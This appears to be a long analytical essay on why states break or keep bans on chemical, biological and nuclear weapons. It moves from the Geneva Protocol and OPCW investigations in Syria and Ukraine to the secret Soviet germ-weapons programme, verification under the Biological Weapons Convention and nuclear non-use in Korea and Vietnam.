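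The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia, although Carnegie Council writes that it did nothing. The League left oil out of the sanctions and added nothing to punish Italy's use of gas. It lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

Japan used mustard gas and other agents in China, where they killed at least 2,000 people and injured 35,000, according to archival research in both countries. Japan denied it at the time. It had not ratified the Protocol, so it had no obligation to China under it. The most serious response was Roosevelt's 1942 threat, which he never carried out.

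Egypt used phosgene and mustard gas against royalist forces in Yemen's civil war from 1963, and also used nerve gas before it stopped in 1967. Some of the bombs had Cyrillic markings, which led analysts to think that the Soviet Union had either supplied the nerve gas or was testing it there. Red Cross doctors who reached a bombed village in 1967 concluded that gas had killed the inhabitants. Egypt denied this and faced no evident consequences.

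Iraq used gas on a much larger scale, starting in 1983 during its war with Iran. Iran says that 60,000 of its soldiers needed treatment. In 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish city of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people and injuring 10,000. The United States was hostile to Iran and said little against Iraq. Reagan administration officials publicly suggested that Iran might have been responsible for Halabja.

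Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract, and on that reading its wording covered only two of these four cases. Italy broke it in Ethiopia and Iraq broke it against Iran, but Yemen's royalists and Iraq's Kurds had no claim under it.

### How the UN came to investigate gas attacks

Survivors of a gas attack usually know what happened to them, but distant governments can doubt their accounts, and those that would rather not act have a reason to doubt them. The Protocol did not appoint anyone to settle such doubts.

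The UN filled part of this gap during the Iran–Iraq war. From 1984 the Secretary-General sent specialists to examine casualties and collect samples, and they confirmed that gas had been used against Iran. In 1987 the General Assembly asked him to investigate whenever a member state reported a possible use of chemical or biological weapons, and the Security Council endorsed this arrangement, now called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the next year. Zanders notes that its legal basis was the Protocol, though states never amended the treaty. The Mechanism has no permanent inspectors. The Secretary-General picks a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and the team needs permission to enter the country concerned.

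Such a team can establish that someone used gas without identifying who did. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin within weeks, but they had no mandate to assign blame, and the Syrian government and the rebels each denied responsibility.

In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. The OPCW's members could act without the Security Council, and in June 2018 they voted to give the task to their own secretariat. The secretariat's investigators issued their fifth report in January 2026, more than nine years after the incident it covered. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*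 (2026), they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

A penalty deters less when it is delayed or uncertain. In the earlier inequality, p was the chance that other states detect a violation and end their restraint. Suppose they are certain to detect the gas, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that they agree on who used it and a 20 per cent chance that they then act. The effective p is 0.1. With δ = 0.9 and L = 1, the expected loss falls from 9 to 0.9. A four-year delay multiplies that by 0.9⁴, reducing it to about 0.59. A government fighting for survival, with a δ of 0.5, would discount the loss by 94 per cent over the same four years.

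Four years is a realistic estimate of the time between a violation and a penalty. Syrian forces carried out three chemical attacks in one week of March 2017. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it had used and the rest of its stock. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of Syria's rights under the convention.

### What inspectors achieved in Syria and what they missed

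Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after the Ghouta attack. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), it joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid air strikes by Washington and its allies. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

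This was a large achievement in the middle of a civil war, and it may have saved lives. The attack on Ghouta killed about 1,400 people by the count Price uses, while the sarin attack in Idlib province in 2017 killed 83. Syria had less sarin after 2014, which probably limited the attacks it could carry out, but its leaders also had reason to fear that another attack on the scale of Ghouta would bring the air strikes they had escaped.

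But the attacks continued. Carnegie Council cites estimates that Syrian government forces had carried out 50 or more by 2018. Some used chlorine. The convention bans its use as a weapon but lets states keep it for its many civilian uses, so removing Syria's declared stocks could not end chlorine attacks.

The inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They have reported 26 issues with it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Besides the 26 declared locations, they had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes 11 years of obstruction by the former regime. Inspectors could identify gaps in the declaration, but they could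 not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them remained in power.

That government fell in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Syria's representative put the total at more than 70 and said searchers had also recovered ingredients for sarin. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, as Defence24 points out, but they were designed to deliver chemical agents.

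Even a cooperative government can lose track of weapons. Former officials told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the inspectors asked the authorities to leave them in place. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a scrapyard, and Syria opened an investigation. By late November, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, had reported "important progress" in the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

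### Russia and the limits of inspection

Inspection is even less suited to finding the small quantities an assassin needs. Russia declared a stockpile under the convention and destroyed it under OPCW supervision. In 2018 attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, later died after being exposed to the nerve agent. Britain blames Russian operatives, while Russia denies ever having had such a weapon.

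In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The OPCW's head replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under the convention, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic. The convention's definition therefore covers epibatidine, but inspectors would not find a few milligrams in a state laboratory however often they visited chemical plants.

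The accusations in Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. The convention settled the Vietnam-era argument over riot-control agents by forbidding them "as a method of warfare" while letting police use them. Ukraine says that Russian forces drop gas grenades into trenches and shelters to drive soldiers into the open, where they can be shot. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reported Ukraine's count of more than 10,000 breaches since 2022 and cited Dutch and German intelligence findings that Russian use was escalating. By November 2026 Ukraine's count had reached 14,000, with soldiers needing medical care in about one incident in five.

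On three visits that Ukraine requested, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front contained the tear gas CS, but it has not said who used the gas. Its power to name perpetrators applies only to Syria, and its members would have to vote to extend it. Ukraine therefore investigated one attack itself, with OPCW help, and reported on 17 November 2026 that a Russian drone had dropped a canister of CS on its troops in September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes this as the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

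*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication. The envoy also accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in January and April 2026, according to *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti. The OPCW endorsed the Ukrainian inquiry's methods, so the inquiry's account of that one attack is fairly strong, but Ukraine is still the only source for the total of 14,000.

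Russia's penalties so far are modest. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organisations over chemical weapons, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*. On 25 November, officials from 34 of the convention's 193 members and from the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*).

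Sudan's government is accused of using chemical weapons in its civil war, but outsiders know less about this case. In March 2026 the OPCW's head said that no member had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The government is investigating the accusations itself. Its delegation said in November that a national commission was checking the reports, according to *Soudan* (2026), from the state news agency SUNA.

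### Whether violators chose victims who could not reply

| User and victim | Reported scale | Could the victim reply in kind? | Evidence of use | User's answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | 15,000 casualties (Soviet estimate) | No | Ethiopian complaints, foreign doctors | Ethiopia was not "civilised" | None beyond sanctions for the invasion |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | At least 2,000 killed, 35,000 injured | Hardly, but the US threatened to | Chinese reports, later archives | Denial | None during the war |
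| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | No agreed total | No | Red Cross doctors | Denial | None evident |
| Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88 | 60,000 Iranian soldiers treated (Iran's figure); up to 5,000 killed at Halabja | Iran not at first; Kurds no | UN specialists | Denial for years | Muted criticism |
| Syria against rebel areas, from 2012 | About 1,400 killed at Ghouta; some 50 attacks by 2018 | No | UN and OPCW investigators | Denial | Loss of declared stocks, air strikes, suspended rights |
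| Russia in Ukraine, from 2022 | 14,000 incidents (Ukraine's count) | Physically yes, with tear gas | OPCW laboratories, Ukrainian inquiry | Denial and counter-accusation | Sanctions on officials and organisations |

The first five rows fit the retaliation account well, but the list alone is weak evidence for it. The pattern could be an accident, because most wars since 1925 have involved at least one side without gas. If the victim had no gas in nine wars out of ten, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that five violations scattered at random would all fall on victims without gas.

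Comparing how one government treated different enemies is more informative. Japan used gas on the Chinese but ordered its troops not to use it on the Americans. Iraq used gas on Iran and the Kurds but not on the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait in 1991. Washington had warned Iraq of severe consequences if it did. Iraq had the same leader and the same weapon in both wars, and his scruples had presumably not changed, so the warning may have deterred him. The speed of Iraq's defeat may also have left its army little chance to use gas.

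A victim's inability to retaliate in kind is not enough to cause a gas attack, as the French war in Algeria shows. Victims who could not retaliate also seldom had masks, so gas worked better on them, as Devereaux's theory of military utility would predict. Ethiopia was not counted among the "civilised" states, so the stigma against gas protected its people less. Explanations based on retaliation, military utility and stigma therefore point to nearly the same victims.

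Iran was a recognised state and a party to the Protocol but had few friends, so its case helps a little to separate the effect of legal standing from that of outside support. China had a powerful friend, but that friend's threats did not stop Japan's gas attacks, perhaps because Japan noticed that no action followed them. In 2013 an American threat of force helped persuade Syria to surrender its declared stock of chemical weapons. An effective threat of retaliation may come from a third party and need not involve gas, but the violator has to believe it.

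Ukraine fits this pattern less easily, because it could fill grenades with tear gas, and Russia says that it does. But the convention gives a victim no right to reply in kind, and Ukraine depends on governments that would object if it did. An army also wouldn't be much frightened by the prospect of tear gas in return. Threats of retaliation are likely to work better when the agent is deadlier.

### Whether Syria strengthened the norm or weakened it

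Soon after Ghouta, Price argued in a guest post on a political science blog that the attack was reinforcing the taboo against gas. He judged the taboo by how violators justify themselves and how others respond, since people can still treat a rule as valid after someone breaks it. Both sides in Syria denied using gas. Price wrote that no country had contemplated intervention when other weapons killed about 100,000 people, but that this changed after gas was used. He contrasted this with the tepid response to Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s and saw no "stampede" of governments waiting to follow Syria.

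The political scientist Charli Carpenter replied that the outrage over gas might have made it easier to keep killing civilians by other means. Price had seen no evidence that anyone would have done more about those deaths if gas had drawn less attention.

Carnegie Council's 2018 article takes the opposite view of the norm, warning that attacks will probably continue and that the controls built after the Cold War will weaken. By the time it appeared, Syria had used sarin again after joining the convention, and Russia had shielded Syria from further punishment. The article barely discusses the force that Western governments used. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the 2017 sarin attack, and in 2018 it struck Syrian targets together with Britain and France.

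Later events support both sides. Syria faced far greater consequences for using gas than Iraq had in the 1980s. In September 2026 its new government was preparing the first court hearing on the attacks, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). As far as outsiders know, no other state has since used nerve agents on a battlefield on anything like Syria's scale. But the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) describes a growing number of allegations worldwide. Britain told the OPCW's members in November 2026 that the norm was "under greater pressure than at any time since this Convention was signed" (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Britain supports Ukraine and was arguing for stronger action, so it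 had a reason to describe the danger in strong terms.

Price's test is better evidence that a norm exists than that it restrains anyone. By his standard, a government that gasses people every month, denies it each time and is widely condemned leaves the norm intact. Soldiers in the trenches would want to know whether the attacks had become rarer, and by Ukraine's count they have not.

It is harder to show that Syria's partial impunity caused what came later. Russia has a veto in the Security Council and a nuclear arsenal, so it could expect to escape serious punishment whatever happened to Syria. Sudan would be a better test, because its government is weak enough for others to punish, but outsiders have not yet established whether it used gas.

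## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

Unlike using gas, making germ weapons may leave no witnesses. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 from the day it took effect, in March 1975, until at least 1992.

### Why the treaty had no inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, although negotiators had until then always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and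 its provisions for on-site verification.

Nixon's motives for renouncing biological weapons are not entirely clear. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified papers on the decision, notes that neither he nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentions it in his memoirs. Germ weapons had military drawbacks. Infected soldiers can fight on for days before they fall ill, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germ weapons to deter one.

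*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says that American officials knew from secret field trials that biological weapons could kill on a large scale. The reviewer finds it plausible that planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's announcement that he was giving them up was meant to persuade those countries that the weapons were not worth the effort. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and giving up biological weapons was an easy way to respond.

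Few governments thought that inspectors could police a ban. Britain itself had told the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons. Vaccine factories, like chlorine plants, could serve civilian or military purposes, and a state that destroyed its stock of germs could grow another from a few vials. Negotiators went ahead because they thought a state that cheated would gain little, so the treaty depended on Soviet leaders also believing that the weapons were of little use.

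### Weapons work under civilian cover

At the end of 1971, just over three months before the convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that had begun in 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says only that the decision came between 1969 and 1971. He and Leitenberg wrote the standard history of the programme (2012).

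Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's task was to run Ferment, a secret programme to genetically engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. A parallel programme, Ekology, worked on weapons against animals and crops. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture had their own facilities. In all, Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

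FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. Figures for its staff are less reliable. A review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the programmes employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, but this figure does not show how many worked there at any one time.

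By 1990, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents (bacteria and viruses that cause disease in people) and the means to deliver them. Soviet scientists hoped to make new strains that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics, but the stockpiles still held only older, unmodified strains. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war. These factories did not need to hold any weapons in peacetime, so an inspector might have found only idle machinery.

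Soviet aircraft could deliver the agents as sprays or in small bombs, but they could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for other writers' accounts of intercontinental missiles loaded with germs. The likely targets were therefore China and Europe, including NATO forces in Europe.

The Soviet state kept the programme nearly as secret from its own officials as from foreigners. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the top leadership made its decisions, and Zilinskas had to reconstruct much of the history from scientists who had heard about it from military colleagues, sometimes in informal settings. The Russian government still keeps the original records of the decision closed. The current director of a Moscow institute that took part has praised the work in an interview as a programme for "biosecurity".

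### From an outbreak to an admission

In April 1979, four years after the convention took effect, an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. It killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 they asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave no one the right to inspect the site. When Soviet doctors presented the contaminated meat explanation in the United States in 1988, some American scientists found it plausible.

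Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by Matthew Meselson, one of the scientists who had earlier thought the Soviet account plausible, then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory in early April. A few weeks of interviews in the city might have settled the question in 1979, but it took outsiders 13 years and a change of government to settle it.

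Better evidence of the whole programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main laboratories and defected to Britain in October 1989. He was the programme's first defector, 14 and a half years after the treaty took effect. If that wait is typical, the yearly chance of detection, p in the earlier inequality, was about 0.07. One case gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a government could expect to keep such a secret for a long time.

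Britain and the United States asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times, without success. They did not take their evidence to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The Politburo had discussed it as early as November 1986, when the proposal was to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else.

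British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced the work was offensive, though their hosts insisted it was defensive. The visits suggest that inspectors could have recognised the programme if they had got inside, but Pasechnik had already told the specialists where to go and what to look for.

In 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it. He did not dismiss the officers in charge, and more defectors reported that the work continued. That September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military laboratories to visits. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on the visits until the three governments gave up in 1996. Western aid programmes gained access to the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and found civilian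 work there. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, so outsiders could not tell whether the programme had ended.

### Why Moscow cheated

Zilinskas gives much of the responsibility to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed genetics, and by the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West. Pasechnik, who knew of the memorandum only through friends, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use molecular biology for weapons. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

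The quotation may be invented, as Zilinskas admits, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov had been their most influential supporter. He could not have succeeded without the armed forces, whose General Staff decided which new weapons to acquire. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological programme for many years, argued for it before the staff. The staff thought the overall military balance strongly favoured the United States, and in 1969 Soviet troops had fought Chinese forces on the border.

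General Andrian Danilevich's comments on chemical weapons illustrate how the General Staff thought. He called them a secondary means of war that had lost its importance once nuclear weapons existed, yet said that the Soviet Union "could not concede to the U.S. superiority in this field". If the staff thought the same way about biological weapons, it could have wanted a large programme without any clear plan to use it. In that case, the weapons' low military value would not have restrained the staff, because it was arming to match a rival.

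The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme, but American agencies had told Moscow otherwise. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they continued to send messages through a double agent, now claiming that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

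The effect of the deception is disputed, even within Leitenberg's own work. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the history he wrote with Zilinskas as saying that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and senior scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both judgements can be right if the Soviet Union would have cheated anyway but made more anthrax because it believed the story. Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

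Some people inside the programme believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, recalled assuming this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no programme. Soviet intelligence had never found one either. But officials who had hidden dozens of facilities behind civilian institutes had reason to think Washington could do the same.

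### Inspection as reassurance

Alibek's visit shows that inspection can reassure governments as well as catch cheats. A government may be willing to give up a weapon as long as its rival does too, but still build it out of fear that the rival has not. Inspectors can reduce that fear by showing that the rival is complying.

Suppose a state assigns a value of 3 to both sides complying, 2 to having the weapon alone, 1 to both sides having it, and 0 to only its rival having it. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability q, complying is worth 3q on average and cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The state therefore complies only if q is at least one half. If inspections raise q from 0.4 to 0.9, the state switches from cheating to complying even though nobody has threatened it.

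Reassurance cannot make a state comply if it would rather be the only one with the weapon than have both sides comply. If the value of having the weapon alone rises from 2 to 4, cheating is worth 1 + 3q, which is more than the 3q from complying, whatever probability q the state assigns to its rival complying. Only the risk of detection and punishment, or a change in what the state wants, could then make it comply.

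The Soviet leadership probably resembled this second state more than the first. Leitenberg observes that no other country had a biological weapons programme when the Soviet one began in 1928, and that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy. The programme also continued after the Cold War, although suspicion of the United States had eased and the December 1991 visits had given Moscow a chance to check for an American programme. The scientists and officers who depended on the Soviet programme had reasons to continue it whatever the evidence about American laboratories showed. Still, inspections in the 1970s could have deprived them of one argument, and might have helped anyone in the leadership who doubted that the programme was needed.

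### Thirty years of attempts to add verification

In the 1990s the convention's parties began negotiating a legally binding verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the proposed visits would not reliably detect cheating and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The Soviet case partly supports the first objection, since scheduled visits to declared sites could have missed an undeclared programme. But it also shows the disadvantage of having no right of access to investigate an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk.

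The parties did not seriously return to the subject until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Some, including Fluegel (2025) at the Carnegie Endowment, described ways AI might help. Zanders was sceptical, noting in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) that the subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that Washington published no plan.

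American officials gave more details at a lunchtime meeting in Geneva that December. The meeting's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to Zanders, DiNanno didn't mention verification until his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, also described many aspects as unresolved but saw the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political interest.

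These tools could help analysts find inconsistencies in large amounts of data. They would be less useful against another Biopreparat, because a government with a secret programme will leave it out of its declarations. Software might detect odd purchases or a gap in publications, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory to find out why.

The working group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and met twice more in 2026. By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Serious disputes remain. The United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Russia and Iran have objected to other parts of the draft. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a further dispute,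 over whether states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September 2026 for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, Interfax reported. But Russia had blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting the previous December, and it has never opened its main military laboratories to the visits it agreed to in 1992. It may hope to embarrass Washington with a proposal it expects Washington to refuse.

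The working group will hold its last scheduled session on 7–11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, the draft would only set up another working group, open to all parties, to discuss verification. It would not create an inspectorate. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether to work instead through the Geneva Protocol, which would at least cover investigations of alleged use.

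### What the ban achieved among states that kept it

CBW Events argues that the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because the United States and Britain had given up their weapons before they signed, and most of the other members probably never wanted any. There were also violators besides the Soviet Union. South Africa ran a small programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the convention. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, built a larger one before the 1991 Gulf War.

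The convention probably did more to keep states from resuming biological weapons programmes. An American president who wanted biological weapons again would have had to leave the treaty publicly or order officials and scientists to break the law in secret. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand that Moscow close its programme, though they had no means to enforce the demand.

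The United States' response to Soviet cheating is the best evidence that its own restraint was solid. If it had kept the ban because it expected the Soviet Union to do the same, proof of a huge Soviet programme should have led it to rearm. It had suspected a violation since 1980 and had a defector's testimony from 1989, yet it did not resume making biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons and a low opinion of germ warfare, so it did not need biological weapons even if the Soviet Union had them. Moscow therefore had little to lose by being caught, since it could expect Washington to go on complying.

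## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

Nuclear weapons, which allowed Washington to do without germ weapons, are under no general ban on use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may build them. In 1996 the World Court advised that using them would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake. A newer treaty prohibits their use, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. *One Year In* (Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, 2026) reports that 99 UN members had signed or ratified the treaty by 2025.

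Even so, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. This restraint is a practice that many scholars call a norm. The world would know of a breach almost at once, so p in the earlier inequality is close to 1. Near-certain detection makes it easier to study the other reasons why governments hold back.

### A taboo, a tradition or ordinary calculation

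Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that using nuclear weapons came to be seen as morally unacceptable after 1945 and that this belief restrained American leaders. By "taboo" she means the belief, not the record of non-use. The taboo can restrain even leaders who do not share it, because they expect others to punish them for breaking it. It also leads officials to put nuclear weapons in a category of their own and to see restraint as part of being a civilised state. As a side effect, people worry less about the destruction other weapons cause.

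Tannenwald argues that nobody can explain the whole pattern of non-use without the taboo, though she does not claim that it explains most cases. To avoid the circular reasoning that is a problem in accounts of the gas taboo, she looks at what officials said while they were deciding. Officials would be expected to discuss targets, costs and escalation if only material factors mattered, but some would also be expected to complain about the taboo or call nuclear use simply wrong if it influenced them.

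In *The tradition of non-use of nuclear weapons*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2009) attributes restraint to a tradition that all nuclear states have kept, which he sees as weaker than a taboo. *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, published in The Strategist, summarises his argument: the effects of a nuclear strike would be so horrendous that the attacker's reputation would suffer, so governments deter themselves. They may also fear setting a precedent for others. A leader can reason this way without believing that nuclear bombs are morally worse than firebombs.

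Other scholars think ordinary calculation is enough to explain why nuclear weapons have not been used. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) describes their view that governments refrain when the weapons offer no military advantage, or when the enemy or its nuclear-armed patron might retaliate. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once each could destroy the other's cities. It explains less well why nuclear weapons were not used in wars against countries that had none, so Tannenwald tests her argument on those wars.

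### Korea

In 1950 North Korean and then Chinese forces drove American troops back. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb the year before but could do little to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still advised against using atomic weapons. They thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe mattered more, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that an indecisive result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

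Some officers disagreed about the targets. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group found many "large targets of opportunity", but almost no troops had trained for atomic warfare. Trials that autumn confirmed that enemy formations would be hard to locate in time to bomb.

Diplomats worried more about opinion abroad. In November 1950 a State Department officer warned that even if atomic bombs achieved no more than ordinary ones, the world would react to them very differently, because it saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". On 30 November President Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, says this was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against the bomb's use.

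Truman once refused to use a nuclear weapon even though it would clearly have been useful. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the dam. The story comes from the diplomat Dean Rusk, who told it decades later. Truman also feared starting a third world war, so his refusal may not have been purely moral.

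By 1953 the American stock had grown from 250 bombs to 1,187, and scarcity no longer mattered. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than conventional ones and should count as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between the two kinds of weapon, and Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. But Dulles admitted that they could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time. Both men disliked the taboo and were speaking in secret, so they had no reason to invent it.

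Yet in May 1953 the Council approved a plan to attack China with nuclear weapons if the truce talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then hit them with atomic bombs. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision. It did not stop Eisenhower from approving a plan that abandoned restraint on both gas and nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether he would have carried it out.

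The Korean War supports only part of Paul's explanation. Officials feared for their country's reputation, but in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) could not recall much worry in Washington about showing that nuclear weapons were usable. Tannenwald found little evidence of such worries in these years.

### Dien Bien Phu and Vietnam

In 1954 American officials discussed dropping three small atomic bombs to save a French garrison under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also hoped to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable, according to a history by the former presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy that Schelling cites. They probably thought the taboo had some force, or they would not have wanted to break it down. But the United States did not even carry out conventional bombing in the battle,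 so the case is weak evidence about why it did not use nuclear weapons.

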